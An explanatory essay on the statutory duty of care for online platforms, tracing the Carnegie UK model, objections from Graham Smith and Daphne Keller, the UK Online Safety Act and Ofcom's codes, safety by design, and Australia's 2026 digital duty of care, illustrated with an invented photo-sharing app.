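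They gave other reasons for refusing a right to sue. The duty concerned a company's systems, and they feared that claimants would add complaints about those systems to claims about particular posts, making the company answer twice for the same thing. They mentioned worries about a "compensation culture" in health and safety and about "ambulance chasing" after data breaches. They pointed out that very few people could afford to sue without legal aid.

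These two concerns are in some tension, since a compensation culture would mean too many claims and a lack of legal aid would mean hardly any. Both could happen if law firms pursued simple claims in bulk and left difficult ones like Nadia's alone. Even so, the cost of litigation is a better argument for adding a regulator than for withholding the right to sue, because a right that few people can afford to use does not harm everyone else.

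Woods and Perrin recognised that a regulator might miss a problem or be slow to act. They suggested a super-complaint, in which a designated advocacy group asks the regulator to investigate a feature of a service that causes harm. A charity could combine Nadia's experience with fifty similar ones and complain about Lantern's recommendations. Other regulators might also uncover systemic failures. *Online Harms* (Perrin and Woods, 2020) uses the White Paper's example of people selling knives to children through social media. Woods and Perrin also raised the possibility of collective actions, like those under data protection law, in which an authorised group could win compensation for users.

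| | Tort duty of care | Statutory duty in the Carnegie model |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | The injured person, through the courts | The regulator, which advocacy groups can prompt with a super-complaint |
| Trigger | Damage of a kind that negligence law recognises | Failure to take reasonably practicable steps against foreseeable harm |
| Proof | The claimant proves all four elements on the balance of probabilities | The regulator proves a failure of the company's systems, also to the civil standard, without tracing one person's injury |
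| Remedy | Compensation | Notices, binding undertakings and fines |

Unless Parliament added collective actions, Nadia would receive no compensation under the new duty. She would keep her existing rights to sue, though they would still be difficult to use. The statute would help her mainly by making Lantern less likely to spread the pictures.

### Graham Smith's objection

Perrin and Woods supported a duty of care by comparing platforms to physical public places. But they also called the common law duty "insufficient" for most social media cases, partly because of how courts treat non-physical injury. The lawyer Graham Smith replied in a 2018 blog post that this "assumes the conclusion", because the common law is insufficient only if platforms ought to be liable for these harms. The comparison with physical places cannot establish that, since the owners of those places are not liable for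 such harms either.

Smith begins with Lord Bridge's warning in *Caparo v Dickman* that it is never enough to ask whether A owes B a duty without also asking what kind of damage A must prevent. An occupier's duty covers personal injury and damage to property. Bryony Hurst's analysis for the law firm Bird & Bird, *The Online Harms White Paper*, likewise describes the occupier's duty as limited to physical injury. Woods and Perrin cite the 1957 Act as a statute that fixed problems in the common law, but Smith points out that it only removed distinctions between types of visitor and added no new type of harm. Even the 1974 Act protects the welfare only of employees, and its duty to everyone else covers only health and safety.

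Occupiers are sometimes responsible for what one visitor does to another, but only in narrow circumstances. In *Everett v Comojo* (2011), a guest at a members' club stabbed two others. The Court of Appeal held that the club owed its guests a duty, since serving alcohol created a risk of violence, but had not breached it, because nothing had suggested that the man was about to attack. A club where people had brought weapons before might have to search guests at the door. In *Cunningham v Reading Football Club*, visiting fans broke lumps of concrete off dilapidated terraces and threw them, injuring a policeman. The club was liable because it knew that the crowd was very likely to include violent people and had done nothing about the terraces, although fans had thrown concrete from them less than four months earlier.

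Both cases concerned physical injury. Smith observes that a theme park has no duty to check what visitors say to each other. A platform would have to predict how words might affect people it knows nothing about, and the lower the threshold for harm, the more lawful speech it would suppress. Smith also cites *Rhodes v OPO*, in which the Supreme Court let an author publish a memoir of childhood abuse despite the claim that it would cause psychiatric harm to his child. The court emphasised the public's interest in reading the book as well as the author's interest in writing it. Letting people appeal when a platform removes their posts does not protect the public's interest, because readers lose the post if its author never appeals.

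Smith accepts that grooming, harassment and intimidation can be matters of safety even when people commit them with words. *Cunningham* also supports Woods and Perrin more than Smith acknowledges. The fans had concrete to throw because of the club's neglect, and the club had seen the danger before. Similarly, Lantern's software delivered the pictures to people who knew Nadia, and earlier complaints could have made that foreseeable. Woods and Perrin cite *Everett* to show that courts have not ruled out liability for what third parties do. But both cases support Smith on the type of harm.

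The best reply is that a regulatory duty need not follow tort. Parliament may impose one wherever it has good reason, and the 1974 Act already goes beyond negligence, because an employer can breach it without injuring anybody. In *Introducing the Systems Approach and the Statutory Duty of Care*, Woods (2021) argues that the scheme's essential elements could work in other legal systems, which suggests the scheme does not depend on the English law of negligence.

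This answers Smith's objection to a statutory duty, but it also gives up much of the analogy. Bars and theme parks are no longer evidence that platforms should be responsible for emotional harm. They illustrate a method, in which those who control a place assess its risks and take reasonable precautions under a regulator's supervision. Parliament still has to justify each type of harm it includes. That is easy for intimate images, because sharing them without consent to cause distress is already a crime, but much harder for distress at lawful speech.

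### Keller on platforms' immunity

The Carnegie model kept platforms' immunity for posts they did not know about. In *Systemic Duties of Care and Intermediary Liability* (2020), Daphne Keller of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society doubted that this immunity would fit easily with a duty to prevent harm. She saw advantages in a regulator because it can consider other users and small competitors, while a court usually hears only the complainant and the platform. Requiring better complaint forms or faster replies would cause few legal problems.

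Duties to search for illegal material before anyone reports it are more troublesome, because claimants usually defeat immunity by showing that a platform knew about the content or controlled it. Under the European Court of Justice's *L'Oréal* ruling, a platform loses immunity if it plays an active role that gives it such knowledge or control. In the Estonian litigation behind *Delfi*, the claimant successfully used the platform's filter for hateful words as evidence of control. In *Mosley v Google*, the claimant argued that since Google already filtered images of child sexual abuse, a court could order it to filter pictures of him.

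Suppose Lantern installs a filter for intimate images to comply with its statutory duty, and the filter misses Nadia's pictures. She sues, arguing that the filter proves Lantern controls what it carries. Lantern replies that the statute required it to act. If the court agrees with Nadia, complying with one law has exposed the company to damages under another. If it agrees with Lantern, Nadia loses an argument that claimants can use today, so the new duty has weakened her existing rights. Keller thought platforms should not lose their immunity for filtering voluntarily, but wanted lawmakers to be open about this trade-off. Keller predicted they would avoid it, or make compliance a condition of immunity and leave courts and regulators to work out the details.

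In a second Stanford CIS post (2020), Keller compares a prescriptive duty, which lists the measures a platform must take, with a flexible one. The Carnegie duty is mostly flexible, which makes Lantern's defence harder because nobody ordered it to install that particular filter.

Woods and Perrin noticed the problem in 2019. They agreed that losing immunity would be undesirable, but argued that not every precaution would have this effect. They also said the European Commission did not think companies became liable by acting voluntarily against hate speech, and that Parliament could create an express "good Samaritan" defence after Brexit. Such a defence would settle the law in Lantern's favour but leave Nadia worse off.

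### The American addiction verdict

Woods and Perrin wrote in 2019 that relying on individuals to control platforms through the courts was "unlikely to work". On 25 March 2026, a young woman won such a case in Los Angeles. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that the jury found Meta and YouTube had harmed her as a child. A verdict in New Mexico came the day before, but the state brought that case, so it is weaker evidence of what an individual can achieve.

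The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million for harm from designs that kept users hooked, not from any particular post. This distinction matters in the United States because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms broad immunity for what their users publish. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and Google had both appealed by mid-July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

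The verdict weakens part of Woods's case. Individual causation was supposed to be one of the main obstacles, but a claimant persuaded a jury that the design of two platforms had damaged her mental health. The verdict also shows that private claims can challenge a platform's design and need not become disputes over removing content.

It would help Nadia less, because the Californian claimant used the services and complained that the companies' own designs had harmed her. Nadia would still have to show that Lantern owed a duty to a non-user, prove that she had a recognised psychiatric illness, and overcome the fact that somebody else posted the pictures. In England a judge would normally decide her claim without a jury, and if she lost she would usually have to pay much of Lantern's legal bill.

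The Los Angeles award also came years after the harm began and compensates only one person. A single $6 million award is unlikely to make a company of Meta's size redesign its products, although a long series of them might. If the verdict survives the appeals, it will be a good argument for keeping negligence claims alongside a regulator, as the Carnegie model does, but a weak argument for removing the regulator.

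## Safety by design and the Online Safety Act, 2019 to 2026

The government worded the duty of care in its 2019 White Paper much as Carnegie had, but planned to set out what the duty required in codes of practice for 11 types of material, each with its own list of actions. Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2019) criticised the emphasis on takedown in *The Online Harms White Paper*. They also objected that ministers had mentioned safety by design, which means removing or reducing hazards when designing a product, without connecting it to any explanation of why platforms were responsible.

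Companies would also have to decide which type a post belonged to before they knew which code applied, which Woods, Perrin and Walsh thought unnecessary. An employer who sees a floorboard sticking up has it fixed without first asking whether someone will break a leg or only twist an ankle. The comparison works best for repairs that have no downside for anyone else. A platform that slows the spread of posts also affects people who have done nothing wrong, so it needs some idea of how serious the harm is.

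### How one duty became several

The draft Online Safety Bill of May 2021 imposed duties covering illegal content, content harmful to children and, on the largest services, content harmful to adults. Carnegie UK Trust welcomed the Bill's risk assessments but pointed out that a company had to act only when content crossed a threshold of harm. A system that repeatedly sent one person lawful posts about self-harm could do serious damage, even though each post might fall below the threshold. On Twitter, a reply from the tea brand Yorkshire Tea to one critic spread so widely that tags from other users swamped the critic's account for a time. Carnegie attributed this to the system's design because no single post was to blame.

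Carnegie also noticed that "proportionate" steps had replaced "reasonable" ones, and that companies didn't have to act reasonably when deciding whether a risk existed. A company might therefore avoid looking at the worst parts of its service.

Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2021) offered Parliament a redrafted Bill in *The Online Safety Bill*, published that November. Its "foundation duty", a general duty concerning harmful company systems, would support two specific duties on illegal content and content harmful to children. Parliament would list the priority harms in a schedule, and the separate duty on harm to adults would become unnecessary. Each company would also have to assess the risks to free expression and privacy, a step missing from the 2019 harm reduction cycle. But the redraft also counted harm to democracy and the economy, which would have made it harder for a company to predict what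 the duty required.

Parliament kept the separate duties. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023. Full implementation is expected in mid-2027, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026). The main duties on services where users share content with each other are as follows.

| Services | Main duties (section of the Act) |
|---|---|
| All | Assess the risk of illegal content (9) and protect users from it (10); let users report content (20) and complain (21); have regard to free expression and privacy (22); keep records (23) |
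| Those that children are likely to use | Assess the risks to children (11) and protect them (12) |
| The largest, in "Category 1" | Give adults tools to control some kinds of lawful content (14–15); protect content of democratic importance (17), news publishers' content (18) and journalism (19) |

The Online Safety Act has no duty to tackle content that is legal but harmful to adults because the government removed it before the Bill became law. *Our policy calls*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, adds that ministers backed away from addressing collective and social harms, which leaves an Act about harm to individuals.

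Farthing and Woods (2024), in *The dangers of pluralisation*, used this history to warn Australia against copying it. They argued that if a duty concerns particular kinds of content, a company assesses its systems only once they are "populated" with that content, which is too late for prevention. The engineers at Lantern, the invented photo-sharing app, choose how its recommendations will work before they know what anyone will post, and a single duty would make them ask at that point what could go wrong. Farthing and Woods also doubted that the Act would cover abusive designs that involve no particular content, such as "dark patterns", which trick people into choices they would not otherwise make.

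The Act requires more foresight than the timing argument implies. Section 9 requires a company to carry out a new risk assessment before it makes any significant change to the design or operation of its service. The assessment must be "suitable and sufficient". Carnegie had found this standard, which is used in workplace regulations, missing from the draft. Lantern therefore can and must forecast the effects of a new feature, but only for the harms that Parliament specified, so the point about dark patterns still applies.

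### What section 1(3) adds

Carnegie UK ended its online harms programme in October 2023 (Carnegie UK, *Online Harms And A Statutory Duty Of Care (archive)*). Woods and Walsh continued the work through the new Online Safety Act Network, which Walsh directs and Woods advises. The network had more than 80 member organisations and individuals by March 2026 (Walsh, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Much of its campaigning relies on section 1(3) of the Act, which the government added in July 2023 under cross-party pressure in the House of Lords. Under that section, the Act's duties "seek to secure" that services are "safe by design", give children a higher standard of protection than adults, protect free expression and privacy, and are transparent and accountable.

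In *Safety by Design*, an explainer that the Online Safety Act Network published in October 2024, Woods accepts that section 1(3) does not widen the duties. She treats the section as a guide to how companies should carry out those duties, and as a benchmark that sets their "minimum content", because courts read individual provisions in the light of an Act's purpose.

Lord Parkinson, the minister in charge of the Bill in the Lords, told peers that the clause made safety by design an overarching objective, but that it introduced no new concepts and accurately summarised the rest of the Bill. A company could use his description of the clause as a summary against Woods, since a summary cannot require anything that the operative sections do not. If Lantern refused to test a feature before launch, Ofcom would need to find the obligation in section 9 or 10 and use section 1(3) to support its reading.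 The phrase "suitable and sufficient" could support such an obligation. The operative sections do not allow for a general duty covering every harmful design, and Woods does not claim that they do. Parliament did not define "safe", and Woods takes the word to cover the problems the Act identifies, without requiring safety to override every other consideration.

### Privacy, security and safety by design

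Woods looks for the meaning of "by design" in two older fields. Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy regulator, developed privacy by design and set out seven principles for it, including preventing problems before they occur and making privacy the default setting. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation made part of this an obligation in European law. It requires organisations to build in safeguards when they decide how to process personal data, and by default to process only the data each purpose needs.

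Security by design applies similar thinking to cyber attacks. Specialists agree that it matters but disagree about what it requires. The principles of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre include making a system hard to compromise and limiting the damage if an attack succeeds. Some specialists think focusing on design is too narrow and want security to cover a product's whole life, including its retirement.

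Woods concludes from these precedents that safety must be an aim from the start of development, and that users should not have to protect themselves. Filters and moderation tools can help, but they mostly work after the event and are not safety by design on their own. Age checks are not safety by design either if a company uses them to avoid revisiting its other choices.

Woods also argues that a company cannot sacrifice a value for convenience or profit if the law requires the company to protect it. This overstates the precedents because, as Woods notes, Article 25 takes account of technical and economic feasibility. The law requires a company to protect privacy, but cost still affects how far it must go. Employers are in a similar position under the 1974 Act.

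In practice, safety by design begins with product testing, in which staff or outsiders try to abuse a feature before release. This can expose mistaken assumptions about who will use it and how. Woods says a company should first reduce the hazard itself, then manage what remains, and put things right afterwards only as a last resort.

The charity Glitch, which campaigns against online abuse, uses a London skyscraper to illustrate safety by design in *A Safety-By-Design Code of Practice*. The concave front of the "Walkie Talkie" building focused sunlight strongly enough to melt parts of cars, and the building later needed a sunshade. A differently shaped front would have avoided the hazard, the sunshade managed it, and paying for the damaged cars would have been remediation.

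### A friend-suggestion feature

Suppose Lantern plans a feature that suggests new friends. Before launch, testers pose as adults and connect with a dozen 13-year-olds, and the feature then suggests other children from the same school. Nobody has posted anything illegal, so a search for bad content would find nothing.

- **Hazard reduction.** Lantern stops showing children's profiles to adults as suggestions.
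- **Hazard management.** Some children have given a false age, so adults will still come across them. Lantern blocks messages from strangers by default and investigates adults who send requests to many children.
- **Remediation.** When a child reports an approach, Lantern closes the adult's account, passes the evidence to the police and directs the child to support.

The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that Lantern knows the true age of 90 per cent of the children, that one suggestion in 1,000 leads an adult to attempt a conversation, and that the management measures stop 80 per cent of those attempts.

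| Each month | Children left in suggestions | Known children removed |
|---|---|---|
| Children's profiles shown to adult strangers | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Attempted conversations | 1,000 | 100 |
| Conversations after management | 200 | 20 |
| Conversations that children report | 100 | 10 |

Remediation starts only at the last row, after contact has taken place, and half the children never report it. Hazard reduction cuts every later figure by nine-tenths, but its advantage depends on the age data. If Lantern knew the ages of only half the children, removing those children from suggestions would still leave 500 attempts, while the management measures alone would leave 200 conversations. Lantern should consider hazard reduction first but cannot assume it will do the most good.

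Children would lose little from the change beyond an occasional useful suggestion, such as a cousin or a coach. Anonymity is a harder case because it protects some users and exposes others to abuse. Woods acknowledges that a company cannot simply design out such a feature.

The existing Act deals fairly well with the friend-suggestion feature. Grooming is one of its priority offences, and section 10 requires services to take proportionate measures against being used to commit them. Ofcom's first code on illegal content recommends keeping children out of lists of suggested contacts. *Holes not fixed*, by the children's digital rights charity 5Rights Foundation, criticises the default settings for children for applying only where the risk of grooming is high. Britain's data protection code for children, by contrast, covers every service they are likely to use. The dispute is about how widely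 to apply the measure. A foundation duty would make more difference to a design such as the one that swamped Yorkshire Tea's critic, where there may be no offence to trigger the section 10 duty.

### Ofcom's codes

A company that adopts every measure in Ofcom's codes that applies to it has a "safe harbour", meaning that Ofcom must treat it as complying with the relevant duties. Civil society groups saw a gap in this arrangement, because a company could find a danger in its own risk assessment and leave it alone if the codes did not cover it. Some companies also worried about the safe harbour. Airbnb argued that prescriptive codes could lead firms to adopt the recommended measure when a different one would work better.

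The Online Safety Act Network proposed that every service carry out "suitable and sufficient" product testing while developing new features. It also wanted companies to address every risk they found. The network placed its wording between the measures on governance and those on content moderation. This followed the order of section 10(4), which lists the design of features and algorithms as an area for action.

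Ofcom denies that its codes deal only with content. In *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, it says the codes will bring changes in governance and design and give users more choice. Ofcom wanted enforceable rules quickly, so it adopted the measures for which it had enough evidence and planned to add others after a further consultation in 2025. It also pointed out that Parliament had created the safe harbour and had required measures to be proportionate, clear and detailed.

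The requirement for clarity is a good objection to the proposal that companies address every risk they find, because Lantern would hardly know what to do under such a measure. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, adds that users need predictable rules too, since platforms remove their posts to comply. But Ofcom could specify product testing quite precisely by stating when it must happen, who takes part and what records a company keeps.

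In July 2025 the government put safety by design first among its strategic priorities for online safety, to which Ofcom must have regard. Woods saw little effect on Ofcom's codes. In November 2026, Woods told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026) that the codes concentrated on takedown and age checks, which the Act specifically required. Woods had assumed, perhaps wrongly, that Ofcom would go further without an "explicit steer". Section 10(4) of the Act did mention design, but only in general terms. A regulator that has to write and defend detailed rules will find it safer to start with what Parliament spelled out, and the Carnegie model made little allowance for that.

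Results so far are disappointing. In October 2026, *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026) reported Ofcom's finding that the new measures had not significantly changed the number of children suffering harm. Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible for the White Paper, told the Lords inquiry that harms were multiplying, so an unchanged number might not mean failure. He may be right, but nine months of data with no comparison group cannot show whether he is. If Woods is right that the codes contain so little safety by design, the figures do not test that approach either. Nash (2024) had warned in *An online safety agenda for the next UK government* that ministers could not treat online safety as finished once the Act had passed.

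The government responded with further measures on 16 November 2026, when Murray laid before Parliament amendments to four codes and a new code on proactive technology (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). Services would check images against a database of known child sexual abuse images, and some would also use software to detect new ones. They would ban users who share such material and remove illegal content from children's recommended feeds. Most of these measures involve finding and removing content or users, although they deal with the category of content for which Woods has always thought removal appropriate.

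Ministers are also preparing to ban under-16s from social media. Woods's explainer describes safety through the exclusion of vulnerable groups as insufficient, which counts against relying on a ban alone. In September, *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* (Nandy, 2026) promised a law that is closer to safety by design. It would require major technology companies to build protections into phones and tablets, intended to prevent children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images.

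### The Safety by Design Code of Practice

On 21 May 2026, 44 organisations urged ministers to adopt a Safety by Design Code of Practice that nine of them, including the Online Safety Act Network, 5Rights and the NSPCC, had written with advice from Woods. They wanted ministers to direct Ofcom to include it among its codes and to define "safety by design" in the Act. End Violence Against Women Coalition's *UK public want social media platforms to be safe by design* (2026) lists the main demands:

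- Platforms test for safety before launch and involve the people whom harm affects most.
- Children's accounts are private by default, and strangers cannot find or message them.
- Autoplay, infinite scroll, streaks and similar features are off by default.
- Dark patterns are banned.
- A named board member is responsible for safety, and the company reports publicly on what works.
- People who suffer harm have a route to redress.

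In a YouGov poll for the network, 84 per cent of British adults were convinced that requiring companies to prove their products safe before use would keep all users safe online. That shows the idea is popular, but the published results include no question about what people would give up for it.

Smith considers the Act fundamentally flawed, doubts that amendments can fix it, and predicts that Parliament will alternate between flexible duties and prescriptive rules. The Code gives this prediction some support, since Woods and Perrin began with a duty broad enough to outlast any particular technology, and eight years later their allies want binding rules on autoplay. But codes were always part of the Carnegie model, and a flexible duty needs detail from somewhere. Smith's point about scale is harder to answer. The government estimated that the Act would cover 25,000 British providers, 80 per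 cent of them with fewer than ten employees. Rules for large social networks would suit few of these providers, so Ofcom would have to limit the Code's stricter requirements to the services that present the risk.

Supporters of the network's approach have begun to apply the same argument to AI chatbots. An article for the campaign group Check My Ads describes the Code and the network's ten-point plan for strengthening the Act as a first step towards holding AI companies accountable for their products. In the YouGov poll, 75 per cent of respondents thought chatbots must be fully safe by design before anyone can use them. Woods questions whether anyone can withdraw an AI model once its developer has made it freely available to download, so testing such models before release is particularly important. Ministers can already use secondary legislation to extend the Act to AI-generated illegal content.

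### Australia's digital duty of care

Australia's Parliament passed its own digital duty of care on 25 November 2026. In May, the Australian Government's *Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) had described a single duty. It would require every service under the existing online safety law to maintain effective systems and processes that provide a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", the phrase from the 1974 Act. A company would breach the duty by failing to take reasonable steps to maintain those systems.

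The law keeps one central duty, but its definition of safety still refers to content. A safe environment is one that protects people from "seriously harmful material and conduct", according to The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026). Children receive additional protection. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argued in September that this narrow definition was unlikely to cover risks to democracy, elections or free expression. The Australian duty is still broader than the British ones in some respects. It extends to AI chatbots and requires services to address risks from their features and tools as well as their content, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*.

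Australia has also moved away from the Carnegie model on enforcement. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports penalties of up to 5 per cent of global revenue and quotes two legal academics who expect the law to let individuals sue when a platform's design or operation harms them. Woods and Perrin had rejected such a right, partly because so few people could afford to use it. Cases in Australia may show whether private claims add to a regulator's work or mostly repeat it.
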